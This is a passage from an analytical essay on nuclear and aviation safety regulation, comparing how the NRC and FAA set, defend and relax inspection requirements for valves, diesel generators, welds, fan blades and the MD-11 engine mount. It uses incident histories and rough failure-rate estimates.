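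The NRC answered that licensees could choose among many methods and could request relief for hardship. It also agreed to link the condition to each plant's code update. That change addressed the time pressure but not the number of valves. Relief requests also take work, and a plant with dozens of awkward valves might have to justify a request for each one.

**Commenters warned that the tests would mean more radiation exposure and longer shutdowns.** Neither they nor the NRC estimated the dose or the extra days, and the NRC again pointed to relief requests. Slides from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2019) later listed tests that would release contaminated fluid, disable safety systems, require workers to remove protective barriers or create a risk of draining the reactor vessel. If a test does any of these things, the objection is about safety as well as money. But the examples do not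 show how many of the 428 positions would involve such hazards, and reading a flow meter during a pump run that would happen anyway involves none of them.

One commenter argued that passive valves should be exempt because disks had separated from stems in valves that throttle a strong flow for long periods, not in valves that normally stay shut. Testing passive valves might also mean running systems that would otherwise be out of service. The NRC replied that the failed Browns Ferry valve had been listed as passive.

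This shows that the label can be wrong, but not that valves that don't need to move are likely to lose their disks. The commenter's account of Browns Ferry was also mistaken, at least for 2010, when trapped pressure and undersized threads caused the failure. Vibration from flow had caused a similar failure on Unit 2 in 1974. A sensible exemption would depend on the strength of the joint, the forces on it, and whether the valve has to move. The industry had a good case for exempting some valves, such as a pump's suction valve that must stay open, since each pump run confirms that it is open.

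Commenters argued that the NRC's condition was an unlawful backfit. The NRC had called it a "clarification", but the commenters pointed out that ASME had officially interpreted the code as not requiring supplementary evidence at every position check. They therefore considered the condition a new requirement that needed a backfit analysis.

The NRC replied that it had published its reading of the code in guidance in 1995 and had repeated it since. It said licensees had always needed some other evidence because the disk is directly visible in almost no valves. It dropped the word "clarification" and said the condition was "emphasizing" existing requirements.

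The 1995 guidance is good evidence that the NRC had not changed its mind, and the agency's reading better fits a test meant to confirm that the valve works. But the code's wording was ambiguous, and its publisher read it the other way. The NRC acknowledged the disagreement in 2011 and told commenters in 2017 that more than five years of work on the ASME committees had produced no consensus on how to improve the text. A licensee could reasonably have believed that it was complying. The NRC's legal claim is defensible, but less obvious than the NRC suggested in its replies.

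The claim about cost is much weaker. The NRC said that where a licensee was already carrying out the code's position check, there would be "no additional resources associated with this condition". This is true only of licensees that had been following the NRC's interpretation. Those that had been watching stems and lights needed new procedures and new tests. The NRC agreed with a comment estimating a year or more of preparation, and gave plants extra time. If the duty was 20 years old, many plants had apparently not been meeting it, and starting to do so would still cost them money. By calling the requirement old, the NRC avoided having to compare that cost with the benefit for each type of valve.

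### How often disks come off

The industry's figures allow a rough version of the comparison. In the cost estimates for its 2022 rule, the NRC divided the industry's total savings among 91 reactors. If each reactor has 214 valves that need the check, the total is about 19,500 valves. One separation a year then gives a pooled rate of about 0.00005 per valve per year.

This estimate assumes that the plant in the comments was typical and that its 214 valves served one reactor. If they served two, the rate doubles. The 30-year study covered only motor-operated valves, while the 214 may include other types, which would make the rate for motor-operated valves higher. More reactors were running in earlier years, which would lower the rate. The count also leaves out any separations that nobody found.

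The number of susceptible valves can be roughly estimated from LaSalle, which had 22 on two reactors. At 11 per reactor, 91 reactors would have about 1,000. If all the industry's separations happened in valves like these, their rate would be 0.001 a year, about 20 times the pooled rate. That is probably too high, because other designs fail too, including the Walworth valve at Browns Ferry.

Neckowicz and colleagues describe four separations in Anchor/Darling valves from 1993 to 2017, which gives a lower estimate. If "thousands" of installed valves means 2,000, the rate is four in 50,000 valve-years, or 0.00008 per valve per year, hardly more than the pooled rate. This estimate could be too low if the report missed some events, or too high if there were many more than 2,000 valves.

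The valves that started the dispute seem to have failed much more often. Browns Ferry had six of the Walworth type, and two lost their disks in roughly 40 years, one in 1974 and one in 2010. That is about 0.008 failures per valve per year, or about 160 times the pooled rate. Two events are very few, and choosing a group because it contains failures inflates the rate. But even the bottom of the usual 95% interval, about 0.001, is about 20 times the pooled rate.

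| Group | Assumed number of valves | Separations | Rate per valve per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All valves needing the check | 19,500 | 1 a year | 0.00005 |
| Anchor/Darling valves, from described events | 2,000 | 4 in 25 years | 0.00008 |
| Susceptible valves, if they account for every separation | 1,000 | 1 a year | 0.001 |
| Walworth valves at Browns Ferry | 6 | 2 in about 40 years | 0.008 |

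The spread is too wide to put much weight on a single figure for "susceptible" valves. Still, the pooled rate could badly understate the danger from a particular group, and the industry's complaint about testing every valve also looks justified. Checking both positions of 19,500 valves every two years takes about 19,500 checks a year. If only 10–20% of separations stay hidden, there would be one hidden separation to find every five to ten years, so each discovery would take roughly 100,000 to 200,000 checks. If all the hidden separations were among 1,000 susceptible valves, testing only those would take 5,000 to 10,000 checks per discovery.

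### From every valve to the susceptible ones

By 2019 the industry group NEI was asking the NRC to let plants test some valves less often, or differently. It proposed ranking each valve by the consequences of its failure and by its susceptibility to separation, using defect notices, past failures and the valve's design. A valve would qualify if it ranked low enough on either measure, and plants would keep reviewing susceptibility as new information arrived. NEI also wanted to rely on leak tests, which some plants could already do less often on valves that had performed well.

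In March 2021 the NRC proposed letting plants wait ten years between checks on valves that were not susceptible, provided they documented the reasons. The same month, ASME issued Code Case OMN-28, an approved alternative to its ordinary code, with a limit of 12 years. At a public meeting in June, the industry asked the NRC to drop the supplementary check for non-susceptible valves altogether or else accept OMN-28 (Basso, 2021, *Industry Feedback on Valve Position Indication Testing and Regulatory Paths*). It also asked the NRC to exempt passive valves or test them only in their normal position, and gave examples of problems a test could cause, such as letting moisture into charcoal filters.

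NEI wanted the NRC to endorse a method developed by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, for judging which valves were susceptible. *NRC Public Meeting on June 14, 2021, to Discuss Supplemental Valve Position* (Scarbrough, 2021) records that the agency was still considering whether to review it. The relaxation would be only as sound as the method used to decide which valves qualified.

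NRC's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2019-2020 Code Editions* (2022) accepted OMN-28 without conditions. A plant may now wait up to 12 years between position checks on a valve if the connection between its stem and disk is not susceptible to separation. No commenter opposed the change. The NRC also allowed a plant to delay the first supplementary check once, until the next shutdown, if it had evidence from the previous five years that the connection was sound.

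The agency refused to delete the condition or to generally allow plants to use the leak-test intervals. The NRC reasoned that a leak test shows that a closed valve seals, but does not justify trusting its position lights. This is right, since a loose disk jammed in its seat may seal well. Plants can still apply to use those intervals for particular valves.

OMN-28 could greatly reduce the number of checks. If a plant has 214 valves and 11 are susceptible, as at LaSalle, checking both positions of every valve every two years takes 214 checks a year. Moving the other 203 valves to a 12-year interval reduces this to about 45, while the 11 valves most likely to fail are still checked every two years.

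The two-year rule may not hold for motor-operated valves, because active ones can follow a separate schedule in the code. The NRC confirmed in 2022 that the supplementary check follows that schedule too, including longer intervals that it has authorized for some plants. The failed valves at Browns Ferry and LaSalle were both motor-operated.

If the valves are sorted correctly, the longer interval reduces safety very little. Even if non-susceptible valves had the full pooled rate and 20% of their failures stayed hidden, their average unavailability from hidden separations over a 12-year interval would be about 0.00006. A susceptible valve with a rate of 0.001 would have an average unavailability of 0.0002 on a two-year interval, but 0.0012 if mistakenly given the 12-year interval.

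Browns Ferry shows how that could happen. The valve's threads, as drawn, were strong enough to withstand the trapped pressure, but the actual threads did not match the drawing. An engineer who judged susceptibility from the drawings alone might have cleared the valve. The 1974 failure and the vibration problems should have prompted a closer look, but TVA missed two good chances to find the fault, in 1983 and 2008. A 12-year interval is easier to defend if the plant has measured or inspected the connection, and if it reconsiders the valves it has already cleared when it receives a new defect notice.

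The condition still appears to stand in its 2022 form, and the NRC's 2026 proposals seem aimed at the wider framework rather than at this check. The July package would widen the scope for alternatives to section 50.55a. On July 1 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the Commission aimed to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One*. gHale reports that the goals of the September package include eliminating outdated requirements and basing more decisions on risk. If these changes become final, a plant may find it easier to argue for a longer interval even for a valve that does not qualify under OMN-28.

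## Nuclear tests that the regulator later relaxed

The 12-year interval reduced testing for valve designs that did not have the fault. In the 1990s the NRC went further and ended special inspections for a design that had certainly had a fault, the emergency diesel generator made by Transamerica Delaval, Inc. (TDI).

### A broken crankshaft

Emergency diesels power a nuclear plant's safety equipment if grid power fails. They stand idle nearly all the time, so faults can go unnoticed. American utilities ordered many TDI engines in the 1970s. The first entered nuclear service at San Onofre in California in 1977, but utilities had little experience with them until the Shoreham plant in New York and Grand Gulf in Mississippi began testing theirs in the early 1980s.

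In August 1983, before Shoreham had opened, the crankshaft of one of its three TDI engines broke during a test. It broke at a crankpin, one of the offset sections that the connecting rods turn. Checks then revealed cracks in the other two engines' crankshafts. According to the TDI Owners Group's *Basis for Modification to Inspection Requirements* (1994), the design was deficient, and the replacement shafts had 12-inch crankpins instead of 11-inch ones. In a solid round shaft under the same load, the extra inch lowers the stress by about 23%.

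Other plants and non-nuclear users were finding faults in other critical parts, so a thicker shaft was not enough. Rajan (1994), in *Operational Experience and Maintenance Programs of Transamerica Delaval, Inc., Diesel Generators*, attributes these faults to TDI's design, manufacturing and quality control. Eleven utilities formed an owners' group, which identified 16 kinds of component with known problems, including cylinder blocks, pistons and turbochargers. The group then reviewed all 150 to 170 kinds of component that affected each engine's reliability, and its members replaced or modified the faulty ones.

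The NRC accepted this work in August 1986, in a safety evaluation known as NUREG-1216. It considered the repaired engines adequate but wrote the most important inspections into the plants' operating licences. This was unusual, because a plant can normally change the details of its maintenance without asking the NRC.

### What the licences required

The most burdensome requirement was to take each engine apart and inspect it about every ten years. A plant with two engines would inspect one at the refuelling shutdown before the ten-year mark and the other at the shutdown after it. The owners also agreed to a single inspection at about five years, which covered only a sample of some parts, typically a quarter.

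Other conditions depended on an engine's parts and the load it had carried. River Bend in Louisiana had to keep its engines below 3,130 kilowatts. If one ran slightly above that for two hours or more, technicians had to check its crankshaft for cracks at the next refuelling. If an engine exceeded 3,500 kilowatts for more than a few seconds, the plant had to take it out of service and inspect it as soon as this was safe. At all the plants, operators had to turn an engine over with compressed air before each planned start to check whether cooling water had leaked into a cylinder through a cracked head.

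The owners knew in advance what evidence would end some of these inspections. One type of piston skirt no longer needed inspection after 750 hours at a specified high load. The compressed-air check could stop after the first refuelling if all the cylinder heads were of the newest type, had passed inspection and had not leaked. Pacific Northwest Laboratories, which advised the NRC, also wrote in 1985 that the cylinder block inspections could be reconsidered after several fuel cycles without significant findings.

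### What the inspections found

In November 1992 the owners asked the NRC to remove the conditions. They had seven years of results and added more in 1993.

| Part | Inspections reported | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engine bases | 52, covering 90% of those in service | No problems |
| Main bearing caps and studs | 108, or half of those in service | No problems |
| Cylinder blocks | Top surfaces on every engine in service | No cracks |
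| Pistons | 91, from a population of 304 | No problems |
| Connecting rods | 42 taken apart, 1,776 bolts checked | No problems |
| Push rods | More than 900 | No problems |
| Turbochargers | 38 | Some bearing wear; broken vanes on four engines |

The figures for connecting rods and push rods come from TDI Owners Group, and the rest from Rajan. The inspections and test runs also revealed damaged valve stems and a leaking cylinder head at River Bend, pitted gear teeth in some water pumps, and four failed fuel tubes. Many of these faults could be found without a teardown. Operators checked for fuel leaks whenever an engine ran, and in one case oil samples had already revealed moderate bearing wear.

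Clean inspections of so few engines are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The engines had run for a little over 9,000 hours in total without a cracked block. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one crack every 3,000 hours. At that rate, an engine that ran for 100 hours a year, about the average, would have a 3% chance of cracking each year and nearly a three-in-four chance over a plant's 40-year life.

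The owners had a better argument for the crankshafts, based on how crankshafts fail. If a shaft is too weak for its load, repeated loading usually cracks it fairly early, and a shaft that survives enough load cycles will probably survive indefinitely at the same load. The owners put the necessary running time at about 750 hours, which most of the engines had passed. A modest number of hours was therefore much stronger evidence than it would be for a part that fails at random. The load limits still had to stay, because survival at one load does not show that a shaft would survive at a higher one.

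The engines would also never run for long by commercial standards. At 100 hours a year, they would run for 4,000 hours in 40 years, whereas non-nuclear users typically ran pistons for 60,000 hours before replacing them. The comparison somewhat understates wear on the nuclear engines, because they had been made to start and take on load quickly, which is hard on the parts. The owners were committed to slower starts, but some had not yet changed their control systems.

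The NRC also gave weight to reliability. In 1990–1992 the median TDI engine had a reliability of 0.9906, about 1% better than the industry average and above the agency's strictest target of 0.975. But reliability varied between engines. In the owners' engine-by-engine figures for the three years to June 1992, the median unreliability of the 20 engines was 0.011, but the mean was 0.018. Six engines missed the strictest target, and one of those also missed the looser target of 0.95. Bad luck could explain some of this, since a single failure in 18 attempts would produce the worst figure. Still, the reliability of a typical TDI engine was weak evidence about the plants with the worst ones, so the case for removing the conditions also depended on the inspection results.

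### The harm done by taking engines apart

The owners argued that the overhauls made the engines less dependable. One overhaul could take six weeks, or 11.5% of a year. They said that without major teardowns, an engine might be out of service for only two weeks during a refuelling shutdown.

The 11.5% applies only to the year of the overhaul. Over ten years, six weeks is about 1.2% of the time, which is still large compared with the engines' median unavailability of 1.8% while their reactors were running. The work was also hard to schedule, because plants did it while the reactor was shut down, when the fuel still needs cooling, and they could usually spare a diesel for only 10 to 21 days. New programmes to manage risk during shutdowns had cut these periods by as much as a fifth.

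Research for the NRC also supported the owners. It found that diesels of every make were less reliable for about two years after a major overhaul, perhaps because dirt got in or because reassembly disturbed surfaces that had worn to fit each other. Mechanics also generally replaced the parts they removed, whatever their condition. An engine overhauled every ten years would spend a fifth of its life in this less reliable period. Like downtime, the extra failures favour a longer interval between overhauls.

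The owners had a financial interest in this argument and openly mentioned the cost of parts and labour. But the finding did not depend on TDI's record or the owners' claims, and it gave the NRC a safety reason, as well as an economic one, to end the inspections.

### An expert who wanted to wait

The NRC asked three outside diesel experts to review the request. All of them favoured moving towards normal regulation, but B. J. Kirkwood thought the agency should wait until the owners had completed at least a few ten-year overhauls. The owners had not completed any when they made their request.

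The NRC overruled Kirkwood, citing the inspection results, the engines' reliability, the harm that teardowns can do and a new monitoring programme, in which owners would track oil samples, vibration, temperatures and pressures and open an engine if these indicated a problem. This is a good answer for crankshafts, which suffer from load cycles, but less convincing for parts that deteriorate with age. Another of the experts, Adam Henriksen, noted that the rubber seals around the cylinder liners decay mainly with time and that the only way to monitor their condition was to pull out sample liners. The owners replied that each cylinder had three seals and that a leak would show up in the oil and water levels. That would reveal a failed seal, but perhaps not one about to fail. Overhauling a few engines would have given direct evidence without the need to overhaul them all.

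The NRC approved the request in March 1994. The load limits at River Bend and Grand Gulf remained, and the owners still planned to overhaul turbochargers about every five years because the inspections had shown that the turbochargers needed it. Each plant also still had to meet the ordinary requirement to inspect its diesels using procedures based on the manufacturer's recommendations.

Relaxing the rules took less procedure than imposing them might have. The NRC staff recommended skipping review by the internal committee that considers new requirements for groups of plants, partly because no plant had to adopt the change. Each plant that wanted the change then had to apply for its own licence amendment. River Bend's application, *LAR 98-07 to License NPF-47, deleting license conditions* (NRC), appears from its number to date from 1998, four years after the approval.

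### Joints that leak before they break

In 2004 the NRC required plants to pressure-test mechanical joints, such as bolted flanges, that workers had taken apart and reassembled during a repair or replacement. A qualified examiner had to look for leaks while the joint was under pressure. The test came from the 1998 edition of the ASME code, and the NRC imposed it on plants using later editions.

Companies objected repeatedly that they already checked for leaks after maintenance, and that the code test added cost, paperwork and radiation exposure. The NRC kept the requirement when it revised the rule in May 2020, answering that the companies' checks "may lack the rigor" of the code test, which specifies the pressure, the lighting and the examiner's distance from the joint (NRC 2020). But the revised wording confused companies, which thought it cancelled some existing exemptions. At a public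 meeting on June 4, they asked the NRC to reconsider whether it needed the condition. On June 25, NRC staff presented a risk analysis concluding that it did not.

In a qualitative analysis, the staff considered several ways an untested joint might cause trouble and judged the risk to be very low. They relied on recent operating experience and on older research into bolts showing that a joint would leak enough before rupturing for a plant to notice and deal with the leak. They also considered other checks that might catch a bad joint: leak tests under the plants' quality assurance programmes, operators' inspection rounds, monitoring for leaks inside the reactor containment, and a pressure test of the reactor coolant loop after each refuelling. If a joint failed anyway, the plant would have its emergency cooling systems and, in many cases, a second set of equipment.

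The NRC dropped the code test partly because of the companies' own leak tests, less than two months after finding those leak tests inadequate. Its account of the change includes no new measurements of how well they worked. The physical argument is more persuasive. A leaking joint is easier to notice than a valve disk that has come off its stem, so even a fairly crude check has a good chance of finding it. Backup equipment is a weaker safeguard because the same crew could have made the same mistake on both sets.

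The rule that followed in 2022 still requires a check of every such joint larger than one inch in nominal pipe size. The NRC had first proposed that each plant define a leak test, but commenters pointed out that plants already had suitable tests under their quality programmes. The final rule requires each plant to verify that the joint is leak-tight by the standards of its own programme, even where that programme would not otherwise require a check. It drops the special pressure test and the code's qualifications for examiners. The NRC also committed to keep monitoring operating experience in case the condition needed to change again.

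A similar argument had persuaded the NRC in 2020 to drop a proposal to require both a crush test and a bend test for one type of joint in plastic pipe. Commenters had said that crushing joints wider than eight inches was dangerous, and that every installed joint already had to pass a visual inspection, a full volumetric examination and a pressure test at one and a half times its design pressure.

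### Ninety-two welds with little left to examine

Inspectors use ultrasound to look for cracks in welds that join different metals. When one side of the weld is cast stainless steel, part of the weld may be hard to examine because the steel's coarse grains scatter the sound. NRC regulations called for a second examination technique to deal with this, and the dispute was about what that technique would add.

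The Electric Power Research Institute objected that the requirement covered 92 welds, about two thirds of which inspectors could already examine completely. A second technique could therefore increase coverage for only about 30 welds. The institute said the work would take a lot of time and expose workers to radiation for little gain in safety.

The NRC agreed. It concluded from the comment and from public meetings in January 2019 that only a limited number of welds could gain much coverage. It would also have to consider about as many requests for exceptions as before, so the rule would not save the agency work either. The NRC's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2015-2017 Code Editions Incorporation by Reference* (2020) removed the provision, and the agency kept handling the difficult welds through individual requests until the industry had a general programme for qualifying the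 inspections.

This argument did not depend on showing that cracks were rare. Its weakness is that an inspector can miss a crack even in a fully covered weld, because coverage measures only how much of the weld can be examined. A second technique might find some of those missed cracks, but neither the comment nor the NRC's reply included an estimate of how many.

### When a reassuring record is not enough

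In 2017, companies cited a low pooled failure rate against the valve rule, but this did not persuade the NRC. In 1983, someone could similarly have described Shoreham's broken crankshaft as one failure among all the country's emergency diesels. That would not have helped determine whether an 11-inch crankpin was strong enough or whether the plant's other two engines had cracks. The diesel owners eventually got their tests relaxed by using results from TDI engines, including results for the parts that had caused the concern.

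Even an engineering argument about the design may not persuade a regulator to reduce testing if the fault is still present. In the 2020 rulemaking, companies asked to inspect only a sample of certain cracked welds. They had repaired these welds around the full circumference of the pipe but had not removed the cracks. The companies argued that the repair reversed the stresses in the weld and should stop the cracks from growing. The NRC replied that the required stress improvement applied only to the inside surface and did not prevent existing cracks from growing. It refused to allow a 25% sample, which would have left some of the cracked welds uninspected.

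## Aircraft parts: engine fan blades and the MD-11 engine mount

Cracks are also a common reason for repeated inspections of aircraft. Every flight loads and unloads the metal, and after thousands of flights this can cause fatigue, in which a crack starts at a weak spot and grows until the part breaks. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of such a fault, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable order covering a type of aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. According to a draft FAA manual, nobody may then operate the product unless they comply with the directive.

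### What the FAA must find

eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* requires the FAA, before issuing a directive, to find that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. Directives are therefore design-specific. One broken part doesn't justify ordering tests on every make of engine, but the FAA doesn't have to wait for a second break if other engines of that model have the same weakness.

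Neither finding concerns cost, whereas the NRC usually has to show that a new requirement justifies its cost. The FAA does estimate a directive's cost, and companies can dispute the estimate and the deadlines because directives normally go through public rulemaking. In November 2026, for example, the FAA proposed replacing landing gear on some Dassault Falcon business jets because of a suspected manufacturing defect. AVweb's *Falcon Owners Could Face $300K Landing Gear Directive* reports a maximum cost of $53.9 million for 178 aircraft, although neither the FAA nor its European counterpart, EASA, had identified any failures in service. Owners could instead rebuild the gear, and the parts would cost about $49,000 per aircraft.

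The FAA can also impose a strict schedule until it has the data to support a looser one. In a directive on repeated structural inspections (FAA, 2026), the agency first proposed intervals with a safety factor of 0.10 because it did not have an approved, published copy of the manufacturer's service bulletin. It later reviewed the bulletin and adopted its intervals. Air Canada asked for a 24-month grace period for some of the new inspections, but the FAA refused because the airline had not justified the delay.

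### How often to look for a crack

A crack differs from a seized pump in that inspectors can find it before the part fails. Their window runs from when the crack is large enough to detect until the part breaks. If the window contains n inspections, each finds the crack with probability d, and the misses are independent, the probability that every inspection misses it is (1 − d)^n.

Suppose the window lasts 4,800 cycles, where a cycle is one takeoff and landing, and each inspection finds 80% of detectable cracks. Inspecting every 1,600 cycles gives three chances to find a crack, so the probability of missing it is 0.2³, or 0.008. Inspecting every 3,000 cycles gives one or two chances, depending on when the crack becomes detectable, and the average probability of missing it is about 0.10. Shortening the interval from 3,000 to 1,600 cycles therefore cuts missed cracks by a factor of about 13.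 For a latent failure such as a detached valve disk, the same change would only about halve the unavailability.

### Southwest's two broken fan blades

On August 27, 2016, a fan blade broke in a CFM International CFM56-7B engine on Southwest Flight 3472, a Boeing 737-700 flying from New Orleans to Orlando. The fracture started in the dovetail, the root that holds the blade in the hub. EASA explains that the engine case initially contained the blade, but debris escaped forwards and the inlet cowl, the ring-shaped cover at the front, came off. Aerossurance's *'Uncontained' CFM56-7 FBO Failures* (2016) compares this failure with the fatal one that followed.

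Overhaul shops had been checking dovetails with a fluorescent dye that seeps into surface cracks. After the 2016 failure, CFM added a more sensitive eddy-current check, which uses electrical currents in the metal to reveal cracks. In March 2017 it also introduced an ultrasonic test that mechanics could do with the engine on the wing and without stripping the blade's coating, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019). The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot order airlines to act.

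The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; CFM International S.A. Turbofan Engines* (2017), published two days short of a year after the failure, proposed requiring the ultrasonic test for certain blades. Southwest asked for 18 months to finish the first inspections instead of the 12 that CFM recommended. It also told the FAA that the rule would cover many more engines than the agency had estimated and would cost correspondingly more.

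The engine count was a fair criticism of the cost estimate but a weak argument against the test, because if more engines had suspect blades, more passengers were also exposed to them. It was a better argument for a longer deadline, since airlines had a limited number of trained inspectors and probes.

The FAA had still not issued a final rule on April 17, 2018, when a blade broke on Southwest Flight 1380. The aircraft had left New York with 149 people on board and was climbing through about 32,000 feet. Part of the engine's cowling struck the fuselage, and a window came out. The rush of air pulled a passenger partly through the opening and killed her.

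The crack had probably started before an overhaul in 2012, where the dye inspection missed it, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues Final Report On Southwest 1380 Accident*. If so, the blade flew with a crack for more than five years. This strongly supports repeated ultrasonic tests, because a sensitive test has several chances to find a crack that grows slowly. The 2017 proposal may not have saved the flight, though. A final rule would have helped only if it had covered that blade and set a deadline before the accident. Even with CFM's 12-month deadline, a rule issued in late 2017 could have left the engine uninspected in April 2018.

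### From one inspection to a permanent schedule

Three days after the accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring a one-time ultrasonic inspection of both sides of the dovetail (FAA, 2018). Operators had 20 days to inspect engines with at least 30,000 cycles. On May 2 the FAA extended the inspections to all CFM56-7B engines and made them repetitive, with the first due when a blade reached 20,000 cycles and the next within 3,000 cycles. In a further directive in December, the FAA let operators use either ultrasound or eddy currents and formally found that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other engines of the same type design.

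The interval for relubricating the dovetails also fell from 3,000 cycles to 1,600. By the NTSB's count in 2019, the FAA and EASA had issued ten directives requiring the ultrasonic test, and airlines and overhaul shops had found 23 cracked blades at several operators.

Each engine has 24 fan blades, and the FAA now counts 4,553 of these engines on US aircraft, or about 109,000 blades. Even if all 23 cracked blades had been on US aircraft, they would be only about one in 4,750. But fatigue depends on use, so this pooled figure is a poor guide to the risk for a blade with 30,000 cycles. The FAA therefore started with the most heavily used engines and gave newer blades more time.

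### A blade that passed its inspections

On July 10, 2026, another CFM56-7B blade broke, on a 737-800 that Malta Air was flying for Ryanair. Fragments destroyed a window, and the man beside it was partly lodged in the opening until other passengers pulled him back. IBTimes UK's *Ryanair Engine Logged Four Suspected Bird Strikes* reports that the engine's blades had passed ultrasonic examinations in November 2025 and on May 24, 2026, the second 253 cycles before the failure.

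The NTSB found signs of fatigue on part of the broken blade, but it also found feathers in the engine. Crews had reported four suspected bird strikes on that engine in the previous year. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary report in August. If the cause was fatigue, the ultrasonic test may have missed the crack, the crack may have been outside the inspected area, or it may have grown from undetectable to large enough to break the blade within 253 cycles. A shorter inspection interval would help with fast growth, but not with a crack outside the inspected area. If a bird damaged the blade, closer inspection after each strike would be a better remedy.

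On July 31 the FAA proposed a new directive with improved ultrasonic procedures and a larger inspection area, covering all 4,553 American engines, according to AeroCorner's *The FAA Wants to Look Deeper Into the 737NG's Fan Blades* (2026). The proposal came after the Malta Air failure, but CFM had been working on the changes before then. The FAA stated that it had no factual information connecting the failure to its proposal, as Travel Extra's *United States FAA mandates expanded CFM56 fan blade inspection programme* reports. CFM has updated its inspection bulletin five times based on what inspectors learned.

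Stronger structures around the engine can supplement inspections. After the Southwest accident, the NTSB called for attention to these structures as well as the blades, because a blade can break away differently than it did in certification tests. In March 2025 the FAA ordered reinforced cowls and other changes on about 2,000 American 737s, but gave airlines until July 31, 2028 to make them, according to IBTimes UK's *Boeing 737 Fan Blade Failure Echoes 2018 US Crash*. The Malta Air aircraft did not have them yet. These changes should limit the damage whether fatigue or a bird breaks the blade, but by the deadline more than ten years will have passed since the death on Flight 1380. In the meantime, airlines have had to rely on repeated inspections to reduce the risk.

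### The crash of UPS Flight 2976

The FAA proposed fan blade inspections after one dramatic failure. It did not order comparable inspections of the MD-11 engine mount until an aircraft crashed, although bearings in these mounts had been breaking since at least 2002.

On November 4, 2025, Flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter, lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The engine tore away together with its pylon, the structure that attaches it to the wing. The aircraft rose only about 30 feet before it crashed. Three pilots and 12 people on the ground died, one of them weeks later.

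The rear of the pylon has two metal lugs, one behind the other, with a single spherical bearing inside them. A bolt through the bearing connects the lugs to the wing. The bearing consists of a ball and an outer ring, called the race, which normally sits flush with the lugs. The inside of the race has a groove for grease.

Investigators found that the race had broken into two rings. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that started all the way around the edge of the groove and made up about 75% of the fracture surface. Both lugs also had fatigue cracks. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that testimony and documents at the NTSB's May 2026 hearing indicated that the broken race had damaged the lugs until they failed.

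### What UPS had to inspect

UPS's maintenance programme required a general and a detailed visual inspection of the mount every 72 months. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* lists both as last done on October 28, 2021, so the next were not due until October 2027. Mechanics had lubricated the bearing 17 days before the crash. A more thorough inspection of the lugs was not due until 29,200 cycles, and the aircraft had flown 21,043.

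The visual inspections were unlikely to catch the fault early, because mechanics could recognize a broken race only after it had split completely and the halves had moved out beyond the lugs. Before that, the crack was hidden inside the mount. If the race on the accident aircraft split after October 2021, no inspection was scheduled that could have found it.

Boeing, which took over responsibility for the MD-11 when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, had added a check for a protruding race to the maintenance manual. But UPS told the NTSB that Boeing never added the check to the federally approved maintenance schedule. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, also reports that UPS's maintenance contractor said UPS had asked its mechanics to look for corrosion, not signs of bearing failure.

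By its own account, FedEx took more care. It had done some inspection of the pylon at every two-year check since 2008, and had replaced bearings that showed early wear and, in one case, a lug, according to FreightWaves' *FedEx’s MD-11 comeback to start with short cargo flight to Miami*. Its record does not prove that the shorter interval prevented an accident, because one crash is not enough to compare the two airlines.

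### How Boeing judged the early failures

Boeing first learned of a broken MD-11 bearing in 2002. The bearing's race had split in half and the forward lug was bent, leaving a gap of 0.032 inches between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing at once and the whole bulkhead, which includes the lugs, at the next heavy maintenance visit. Aviation Week reports that investigators found no evidence that Boeing had put the case through its formal safety review.

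In September 2007 a maintenance company found another broken race, this time with a crack in a lug. Boeing did review this case, and told the FAA that it was "not a safety issue". It gave three reasons: its analysis predicted that a lug crack would hardly grow, the second lug would hold if the first failed, and mechanics would find the damage. Boeing assumed that the general and detailed inspections each took place every 60 months and alternated, so that somebody would look at the mount every 30 months.

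Someone could have noticed weaknesses in two of these reasons at the time. The lugs are a poor example of independent backups because they share a bearing, and a broken race can change the load on both. The third reason depended on airlines following the assumed schedule. But the accident aircraft had both visual inspections on the same day, every 72 months, so up to six years could pass between inspections instead of two and a half.

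Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and recommended the new part in a service letter in May 2008. The letter described only the 2007 case and did not mention the cracked lug. Within nine months, Boeing had three more reports of bearing trouble, one of them with a deformed lug. In a revised letter in February 2011, Boeing told airlines of four broken races on three aircraft, again without mentioning damage to the lugs, and stated that the failure would not create a "safety of flight condition".

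Boeing recommended installing the redesigned bearing when an old one needed replacing, but airlines could still install the old type. The letter's advice was not mandatory either. UPS reviewed both letters and decided it did not need to do more.

In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to relax the schedule for detailed inspections of 104 important structural parts of the MD-11, including the lugs, by moving the first inspection from 19,900 cycles to 29,260. Boeing supported the request with a calculation of fatigue life from the aircraft's original certification, and the FAA approved the change. In AVweb's *Guest Post*, Teresa Konopka, a safety engineer who used to work at Boeing, lists five earlier bearing failures, all on aircraft with between 6,058 and 13,650 cycles. Under the original schedule, the accident aircraft's first detailed inspection would have been due 1,143 cycles before it crashed.

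### What the FAA has ordered since

On November 8, 2025, four days after the crash, the FAA prohibited all MD-11 flights until operators had inspected the aircraft and corrected any faults by a method the agency approved. Six days later it extended the order to the DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, because the two designs are similar. FAA (2025) noted that the cause was still under investigation. The agency grounded the fleets without needing proof that every aircraft had a cracked bearing, and before anyone had worked out what inspection would be adequate.

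The FAA let the MD-11 return to service in May 2026 after approving Boeing's plan. Each aircraft needs new bearings in its wing engine mounts and more frequent inspections, and operators must replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles. FedEx planned to remove the pylons from 29 aircraft at 16 locations and ship the pylons to its maintenance centres for the work. UPS retired its MD-11 fleet instead.

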